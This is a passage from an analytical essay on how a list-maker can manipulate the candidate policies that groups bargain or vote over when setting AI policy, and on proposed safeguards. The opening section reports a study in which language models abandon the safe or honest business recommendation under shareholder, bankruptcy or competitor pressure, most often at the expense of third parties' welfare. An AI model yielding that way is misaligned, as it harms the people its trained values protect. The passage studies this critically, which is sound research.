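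### What a trained model will still recommend

A developer can narrow the options again after a consultation ends, because training determines which behaviors the model will readily produce. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, measures this for business advice. The study concerns limits that AI vendors place on recommendations, not bargaining. Its behavioral feasible set contains the probabilities with which a model can recommend each option, rather than the utilities that groups can reach, as in bargaining theory.

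Let p₀ be the model's probabilities under a neutral prompt and p its probabilities under some other prompt. The behavioral feasible set contains every p for which

D(p ‖ p₀) ≤ κ.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in units called nats. The limit κ depends mainly on the vendor's training. A customer can use prompts to move the model within the set but can't enlarge the set.

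Outsiders can't observe κ, so Park calculates the smallest value that a given change would require. Suppose the model picks one of two options with probability p₀, which is more than one half. To push that probability below one half, κ must be at least

−½ ln[4p₀(1 − p₀)].

The minimum needed to change the model's recommendation rises with the strength of the default, from 0.51 nats if p₀ is 90 percent to 1.61 if it is 99 percent and 2.76 if it is 99.9 percent.

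Park wrote 20 business scenarios about physical safety, honesty, privacy, fairness, personal autonomy and the welfare of third parties. Each offered one option that fit vendors' published values and one that put a business goal first. In one scenario, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the levels, or halt production and find the source.

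Park tested Llama 3.1 8B before and after its alignment training, along with two small commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered every scenario 50 times under a neutral prompt and 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: shareholders demanding immediate cost cuts, looming bankruptcy, and competitors who had already chosen the business option and were gaining from it. A reversal means that the model chose the aligned option in at least half of its answers under the neutral prompt and in less than half under pressure.

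| Result | Llama before | Llama after | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned answers, neutral prompt | 49% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Scenarios with at least half aligned | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Aligned answers under pressure, in those scenarios | 43% | 82% | 74% | 98% |
| Reversals | 20 of 30 (67%) | 5 of 57 (9%) | 15 of 60 (25%) | 1 of 60 (2%) |

None of the three trained models reversed on physical safety or honesty. They reversed most often on third parties such as suppliers' workers and contractors, with GPT reversing in 78 percent of cases, the trained Llama in 33 percent and Claude in 11 percent.

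The formula predicted reversals fairly well for the trained Llama. Two of the four scenarios that required less than 0.3 nats reversed under some kind of pressure. None of the nine that required more than 1 nat, or in which all 50 neutral answers were aligned, reversed. The commercial models GPT and Claude both chose the aligned option every time under the neutral prompt, so neither the formula nor a customer who saw only those answers could have predicted that GPT would reverse 15 times as often. In five of GPT's reversals, all 50 answers switched.

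The comparison between the two versions of Llama also has problems. Under the neutral prompt, the untrained model chose each option about half the time, and with 50 answers a result can easily move by seven percentage points through chance, so some of its reversals may be noise. That near-even split may also reflect random answers rather than susceptibility to persuasion. The aligned option was always second and labeled B, so if training made the model favor B, the result would look like a change in values.

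Park concludes that better prompting can't solve the problem, but the evidence for that is limited. The models had to answer with a single letter, and the pressure consisted of a sentence or two. The defaults persisted under this mild pressure, but the study didn't test a detailed company policy or a direct instruction to weigh the options differently, either of which might change them.

### Which stakeholders come first

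In a second experiment, both versions of Llama ranked five stakeholders in eight business decisions, including cutting costs, moving a factory and choosing suppliers. The stakeholders were shareholders, employees, customers, local communities and sustainability, each with a short request. Each version produced 400 rankings.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
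| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
| Shareholders' average position | 1.82 | 3.01 |
| Customers' average position | 2.88 | 1.88 |

Employees also moved up. But training mainly changed who came first and hardly made the rankings more equal. Park gave five points for first place down to one for last, converted the points to shares, and added up how far each share was from an equal 20 percent. The total was 0.316 before training and 0.300 after, while a model that always gave the same ranking would score 0.4.

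Park infers that balanced priorities are hard to achieve, but the paper's formula doesn't support this. To reduce the total difference from I₀ to ε, κ must be at least ½(I₀ − ε)². For perfect equality, this minimum is only about 0.05 nats, roughly what it takes to reverse a 65 percent preference between two options. The true requirement may be higher, but the experiment included no attempt to change the rankings with prompts.

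These rankings would matter for agenda control if a developer used a model to draft or shortlist the candidate policies. The untrained Llama might favor policies that suit shareholders, while the trained one might favor policies that suit customers. Either could shape the list before any group saw it, although Park didn't test models in that role.

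## Which safeguards have been proposed, and what does each prevent?

A safeguard against one of the list-maker's moves often does not prevent the others. For example, letting the groups nominate policies makes it harder for the list-maker to omit one, but it also lets the groups nominate decoys. Most of the safeguards in the table come from voting theory or follow from results on the three bargaining rules, and only a few come from work on AI.

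| Safeguard | Move it targets | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Open nomination | Omission | Online consultations, voting theory |
| Required minimum list | Omission | Inference from bargaining theory |
| Independent list-maker | Any move that serves the developer | Inference |
| Right to amend listed policies | Packaging | Inference from bargaining theory |
| Searching for unlisted options with a language model | Omission | Public consultation, including on AI |
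| Minimum gain for each group | Lopsided new winners | Inference from bargaining theory |
| Reference points fixed in advance | Decoys | Inference from bargaining theory |
| Ideals based only on policies the developer would deploy | Decoys | Inference from bargaining theory |
| Voting rules that ignore clones | Decoys that resemble a listed option | Voting theory |
| Collecting preferences before the list is final | Omission and decoys | Voting theory |
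| Public input at every stage of development | Options ruled out early | AI |

### Opening up the list

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) points out that British voters in the 2016 Brexit referendum could choose only between the status quo and a clean break with the European Union, even if an intermediate option would have had much more support. Open nomination addresses this problem by letting participants add their own options, as on Polis, an online platform where people submit statements about a policy question and vote on one another's.

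Giving each group the right to nominate policies rewards compromise under the Nash rule. Suppose each group may nominate one policy from A, B, C and a compromise worth (6,6). If Group 1 nominates A or C, Group 2 can win by nominating B, whose product of 30 beats 28 and 12. Group 1 does better by nominating the compromise, which wins with a product of 36 and gives Group 1 a payoff of 6 instead of 5. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the groups can end up competing by nominating decoys. If Group 1 may nominate both A and C while Group 2 nominates B, A wins unless Group 2 also nominates a decoy such as (1,12).

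Open lists can also be flooded with nominations. When the developer knows the groups' utilities, adding a thousand losing policies doesn't change which single policy wins under the Nash or egalitarian rule. But people would have to rate all thousand, and many would skim or give up. Giving each group the same small number of nominations keeps the list short, though a group whose members disagree would then have to decide whose policies to nominate. Someone could instead remove weak or repetitive nominations, but that would again give one person the power to omit policies.

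A required minimum list limits which policies can be deleted, but it protects the groups only if it contains good policies. An obvious choice is to require each group's favorite, which in the running example puts B and C on the list. If the developer also lists A, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks A, so the requirement has put the decoy on the list. The Nash and egalitarian rules pick B. A minimum list therefore needs at least one policy drafted as a compromise, and the groups need to know which rule will apply before they agree to the list.

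An independent panel could write the list instead of the developer. The panel would have no product to protect, but it would have the same power over the outcome, and its members might favor certain policies. It would depend on the developer to learn which policies are technically possible. Under the Nash and egalitarian rules, letting each group add one policy to the list would limit the panel's power, because the panel could no longer keep out a compromise that either group knew about and wanted.

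Packaging calls for a different safeguard, the right to amend. In the earlier example with two issues, a developer could leave out the compromise worth (9,9) by listing only (10,−10) and (−10,10). If either group may change a listed policy's position on one issue, Group 2 can take (10,−10), switch the issue it cares about most, and get (9,9). This is also much easier than listing every combination, since ten yes-or-no issues have 1,024 combinations, while two listed policies allow only 20 such amendments.

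### Searching for options nobody has listed

Nomination can't help if nobody thinks of the right policy. Fish and colleagues use a language model to search for it. Their method, generative social choice, turns people's written opinions into a slate, a short set of statements that represents the range of views. Any well-formed, relevant statement is a candidate, including those nobody has written yet.

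The procedure asks the model two kinds of question. A discriminative query predicts how highly a given person would rate a given statement. A generative query takes a set of people and a number r, and writes the statement whose r-th highest rating among those people is as high as possible. To choose k statements for n people, the procedure works as follows, leaving rounding aside:

1. Set r to n/k, and ask for the best statement for r of the people who remain.
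2. Add that statement to the slate.
3. Predict how everyone who remains would rate it, and remove the r people with the highest ratings, who now count as represented.
4. Repeat until the slate has k statements.

Fish and colleagues prove that, if the model answers perfectly, the slate satisfies balanced justified representation. This condition requires a way of matching n people to k statements, with about n/k people per statement, that ignores no large group with shared views. Suppose 100 people get five statements. If all 20 members of a group would rate some possible statement at least 5 out of 6, at least one member must be matched to a statement that that member rates at least 5.

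The proof looks at the step that removes the first member of that group. All 20 are still present when that step begins, so the model can find a statement that at least 20 people rate 5 or higher. The procedure then removes the people who rate that statement highest, so everyone it removes, including that first member, rates it at least 5. The condition guarantees little to the other 19, but it holds against every possible statement, not just those on a list. Flooding can't weaken it because it is based on the number of people rather than submissions, though fake participants could still distort the slate.

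A representative slate can be a poor candidate list for bargaining. With two equal groups and a slate of two, the procedure looks for a policy that half the people rate highly. If (12,1), (1,12) and (6,6) are all possible, it lists the two extremes and omits the compromise (6,6), which has a Nash product of 36 compared with 12 for each extreme. With a slate of one, the group it must satisfy includes everyone, so the procedure maximizes the lowest rating and finds (6,6). If the ratings are on a common scale, this is the egalitarian rule applied to every possible policy. A developer using this method to draft a list would need to run it with several slate sizes, including one.

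In a pilot, Fish and colleagues collected 100 US residents' views on abortion and used GPT-4o to produce five statements. They then matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of the statements, and 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". In a separate test, the model's predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. The model was worse at finding groups of people who might agree, so the researchers used a clustering program for that step and had the model write a statement for each group.

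Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, report that another pilot, with hundreds of participants, applied the method to an AI question, how far chatbots should adapt to their users. They also work out how much of the guarantee survives when the model makes mistakes, using four measures of error:

- β is the largest error in a predicted rating.
- δ is how far the ratings of a generated statement may fall short of the requested level.
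- γ is the fraction of the best statement's supporters that the generated one is sure to attract.
- μ is the fraction of the permitted length within which the model effectively searches.

With such errors, a group must be 1/(γμ) times as large to be guaranteed representation, and the guaranteed rating falls by 2β + δ. If γ and μ are both 0.8 and β and δ are both 1, the group of 20 grows to 32. If there is a possible statement that all 32 members rate 6, the guarantee is only that one of them will get a statement they rate at least 3. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss in ratings.

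They tested their version on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from a Polis consultation about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Between 5 and 19 percent of the alternative statements they sampled exposed a group that the slate had failed to represent. All four simpler methods did worse on every dataset. But GPT-4o also estimated the ratings used to judge the slates, so the test doesn't show whether the people themselves would have felt represented.

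The search moves some of the list-maker's power to whoever chooses the model and writes its instructions. Boehmer and colleagues warn that GPT-4o's answers can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and may be biased. A model could also omit some policies without anyone intending it, either because it has difficulty generating them or because its training discourages it from proposing them.

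### Floors and fixed reference points

A wider search also finds more new winners, including lopsided ones such as (16,2), which beats B under the Nash rule. Requiring a minimum gain for each group would limit how lopsided a winner can be. A floor of 4 excludes (16,2) and C but keeps A and B. Applying the floor before calculating the ideal point also stops C from acting as a decoy. But a floor of 6 would exclude A and B as well. Whoever sets the floor can choose a level that only a favored policy meets, so the groups would have to agree on it before seeing the nominations.

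Decoys work by moving a reference point, so they have no effect if the groups fix the reference points before anyone writes the list. The Nash rule needs only a fixed disagreement point, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also needs fixed ideals. If the groups settle on ideals of 7 and 6 in advance, adding C leaves the scores of A and B unchanged, and B still wins. The rule then satisfies IIA, because no policy's score depends on the rest of the list. In effect, it becomes an egalitarian rule that measures each group's gains in units of its fixed ideal.

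Fixing the ideals protects against decoys, but it removes the rule's main attraction, its sensitivity to what each group could actually get. If engineers later found a policy worth 12 to Group 1 that the developer was willing to deploy, the fixed ideals would not reflect it. Whoever sets the ideals could also steer the outcome openly, without a decoy. Setting them at 12 and 6, for example, would select A even if C were never listed.

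A compromise is to let a policy raise a group's ideal only if the developer commits to deploying it if chosen. This excludes policies that the developer can't build or can't lawfully release, but not C, which the developer can safely promise to deploy because C will lose. The promise would deter decoys like C only if it carried a real chance of deployment. If the developer had to deploy a policy drawn at random from the list 5 percent of the time, and the list were A, B and C, then C's chance would be 1 in 60. A developer that wanted A and dreaded C would still add C unless the harm to it from deploying C instead of B were more than about 56 times its gain from getting A instead of B. A larger chance would deter more decoys but would also expose the groups to bad policies more often.

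### Keeping near-duplicates from changing the result

Voting theorists have studied near-duplicates for decades because similar candidates can split a vote. In Oregon's 1934 election for governor, the Democrat won with 116,677 votes although two Republicans, one running as an independent, together received 182,442. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) use this case in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* to introduce two conditions on voting rules.

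The older condition, independence of clones, goes back to Nicolaus Tideman in 1987. Candidates form a set of clones if no voter ranks any outsider between them. Adding or removing one clone must not change whether some member of the set wins, or whether any outsider wins. Berker and colleagues illustrate the condition with twelve voters, each of whom ranks the candidates from top to bottom:

| 3 voters | 2 voters | 4 voters | 3 voters |
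|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | a₂ | b | c |
| a₂ | a₁ | c | a₂ |
| b | b | a₂ | a₁ |
| c | c | a₁ | b |

The candidates a₁ and a₂ are clones. If a₂ doesn't run and each voter votes for one candidate, a₁ wins with 5 votes to 4 for b and 3 for c. If a₂ runs, it takes two of a₁'s votes, and b wins with 4. Plurality voting therefore violates the condition.

The single transferable vote avoids this. It repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. Here a₂ is eliminated first, and its two votes pass to a₁. Then c is eliminated, and a₁ beats b by 8 votes to 4. Without a₂ as a candidate, a₁ would still win.

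Yet nine of the twelve voters prefer a₂ to a₁. Independence of clones protects the pair against b and c but doesn't ensure that the better of the two wins. Composition consistency, a stronger condition, does ensure this by requiring the rule to give the same result as a two-step contest, first between sets of clones and then within the winning set. Here the pair wins the first step and a₂ wins the second. Without this condition, someone listing drafts of an AI policy could add a slightly worse version of a popular draft and see that version win.

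Several well-known rules that are independent of clones, including the single transferable vote, fail the stronger condition. Berker and colleagues show how to repair any rule that treats all candidates alike, by sorting the candidates into nested sets of clones and running the rule on each level in turn. The repair works only on exact clones. If even one voter ranks another candidate between two nearly identical drafts, the drafts no longer count as clones, and this seems likely to happen when thousands of people rate long texts.

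Neither condition suits the three bargaining rules, because both define clones by rankings alone. Group 1 ranks C, A, B and Group 2 ranks B, A, C. A and C count as clones because they are next to each other in both rankings, even though Group 1 values C at 12 and A at 7. All three rules therefore fail. Adding C makes A beat B under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, a clone of A with values (16,2) beats B under the Nash rule, and one with values (5.5,5.5) beats B under the egalitarian rule. A useful condition for bargaining would have to treat two policies as clones only if every group valued them almost equally. Halpern and colleagues say that a similar fix for reward learning shifts the difficulty from detecting duplicates to deciding how similar two options must be to count as clones.

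### Will sponsors withdraw their own policies?

A policy's own supporters may also keep it off the list. Under plurality voting, the supporters of a₂ have good reason to withdraw it, because b wins if a₂ runs. Economists call such decisions strategic candidacy. In a general model from 2001, Bhaskar Dutta, Matthew Jackson and Michel Le Breton showed that only a dictatorial rule both respects unanimous first choices and never gives a candidate a reason to drop out when all the others run.

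Berker and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that candidates prefer winners similar to themselves, with similarity measured by the smallest set of clones that contains both. A candidate then does at least as well by running as by dropping out under any rule that is independent of clones, whatever the others do. Sponsors of AI policies could likewise nominate their preferred versions without fear of hurting a similar one, provided that the groups vote by ranking.

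Sponsors may still not believe that running is safe. Under the single transferable vote, someone who compares only the worst result of a₁ running (b is eliminated and c wins) with the best result of a₁ staying out (a₂ wins) might withdraw. With a composition-consistent rule, the organizer can wait to ask a₁ until the pair has already won. The worst result of running is then a win for a₂, which is also the best result of staying out, so running is obviously safe.

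The delayed question also helps participants who distrust the organizer. The organizer can promise each candidate that, if it runs, a member of its smallest set of clones will win. The candidate can check that promise from the result, without auditing the count.

### Controlling the order of proposals

Someone who can't change the options may still control when each one comes up for a vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a setter who makes one proposal per round. A majority chooses between the proposal and the current default, the winner becomes the next default, and the policy left after the last round takes effect. The setter can't commit to later proposals in advance. Voters know this and take later rounds into account when they vote.

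The setter's power depends on a condition called manipulability, which holds when, for every policy other than the setter's favorite, there is another that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. If there are finitely many policies and nobody is indifferent between any two, then with enough rounds the setter gets its favorite from every starting point exactly when this condition holds. One round fewer than the number of policies is enough.

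The earlier version of the paper, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, works through an example with three voters. The setter ranks four policies w, x, y, z. Voter 1 ranks them z, w, x, y, Voter 2 ranks them x, y, z, w, and Voter 3 ranks them y, z, w, x. The default is z, and there are three rounds:

1. In the last round, the setter proposes its favorite among the policies that a majority prefers to the default. This replaces z with y, y with x, or x with w.
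2. If y is the default in the second round, the setter proposes x. Accepting x leads to w in the last round, and rejecting it leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so the proposal passes.
3. In the first round, the setter proposes y. Accepting y leads to w. Rejecting it leaves z in place with two rounds to go, which leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 again prefer w, so y passes.

The setter ends up with w, although all three voters prefer z to w. If the setter had to announce the whole sequence in advance, the best it could get from these voters would be x.

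Publishing the order of votes beforehand, an obvious safeguard, can backfire by helping the setter. Ali and colleagues change the example so that a majority prefers x to both w and z. A setter who proposes in real time then gets only x, but one who commits beforehand to proposing w first and y second gets w, because voters accept w to avoid ending up with y.

Removing the deadline may constrain the setter more reliably. Ali and colleagues cite earlier models in which the setter has much less power because voters can always reopen the question. They also find that a setter can gain by bundling issues. In the standard model, policies that vary along three or more dimensions almost always satisfy manipulability, so adding a settled issue to a vote on one or two others can give the setter control.

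Unlike majority voting, bargaining gives every group a veto. A group will veto any move away from its favorite policy, so manipulability fails whenever some group's favorite differs from the setter's. For example, if B is already in place, a setter who wants A or C can't replace it because Group 2 would refuse. But if the groups start from disagreement, the setter can offer only C. Both groups gain something by accepting, and refusing would only bring the same offer again. The veto therefore keeps a group from ending up worse off than the default, but the group may still gain almost nothing. Applying the bargaining rule once to the complete list prevents this, because nobody can hold back A and B.

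### Asking for preferences before settling the list

In *Agenda Manipulation-Proofness, Stalemates, and Redundant Elicitation in Preference Aggregation*, Vannucci (2022) lets the participants propose which options to consider. The theorems concern rules that turn individual rankings into a collective ranking, and the timing is decisive.

In the parallel procedure, everyone submits a proposed list and a ranking of all admissible options at the same time. Many rules can then resist manipulation of both the list and the rankings while treating participants equally and respecting unanimity. This holds if participants prefer collective rankings that are closer to their own. The rules sometimes produce stalemates, in which two options tie even though everyone prefers one of them.

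In the sequential procedure, the participants first settle the list and then rank only the options on it. Preventing manipulation of the list requires Arrow's independence condition, under which the collective ordering of two options may depend only on how people order those two. If we add a minimal requirement that several people can influence the result, the only rule left declares every option tied. If the rule must also respect unanimity, no rule meets all the requirements, which is Arrow's impossibility result.

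The parallel procedure ranks every admissible option first and then takes the order of the listed options from that ranking, so dropping an option can't change how the others compare. The sequential procedure has no information about how people rank the dropped options. To keep the remaining options in the same order whichever ones someone drops, it can't use information about the dropped options even before they are dropped.

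Vannucci's method suggests a safeguard, although the theorems don't cover utilities or bargaining rules. A developer could ask the groups to rate a broad pool of policies, set the disagreement and ideal points from that pool, and only then choose the final list. Dropping C from the list would no longer change the Kalai–Smorodinsky choice between A and B. However, people would have to rate many policies that never reach the list, and a decoy in the pool would still shift the outcome. Vannucci also assumes that a separate procedure has already decided which options are admissible, so whoever controls that procedure can still influence the outcome.

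### Who decides what is off the table?

Some policies that a group might nominate have to stay off the list, such as one under which an assistant explains how to build weapons or one that breaks privacy law. But the people who exclude these policies could also remove a harmless one that the developer finds inconvenient. Such a removal would at least be visible if they wrote down the grounds for exclusion before nominations opened and recorded every rejected policy, even one that was sure to lose, with the reason for rejecting it.

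Many exclusions happen long before anyone proposes a policy. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that the public should have a say throughout an AI system's development, and they match each decision to a problem that voting theorists have studied. Four of their examples are:

| Decision | Alternatives | Possible method |
|---|---|---|
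| Whether to allow a use | Tests the system must pass, and the required scores | Vote for a set of tests, take median scores |
| Training data | Mixtures of different types of data | Combine people's preferred proportions |
| Model architecture | Architectures that can do the task | Vote for one, or let groups veto some |
| Alignment | Values for a written constitution | Vote for a set of values |

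Each decision has its own candidate list. For architectures, Bachmann and colleagues suggest restricting the vote to architectures powerful enough for the task, but they also warn that developers can easily cite technical requirements to justify disregarding public opinion. To prevent this, they want a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, to settle questions like how much weight each group gets. They don't design such a council or propose other specific institutions, and they leave open how to identify the stakeholders.

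Bachmann and colleagues' work also contains a possible check for omission in a running system. An auditor takes one of the system's outputs, samples other outputs it could have given, and counts how often all stakeholder groups prefer the sampled output to the actual one. A high count would mean the system regularly passes over options that are better for everyone. The test can't detect the omission of a policy that one group likes and another doesn't, which is the usual case in bargaining. Bachmann and colleagues add that sampling can easily miss good alternatives unless the auditor understands the range of possible outputs well, and they suggest letting stakeholders propose alternatives.
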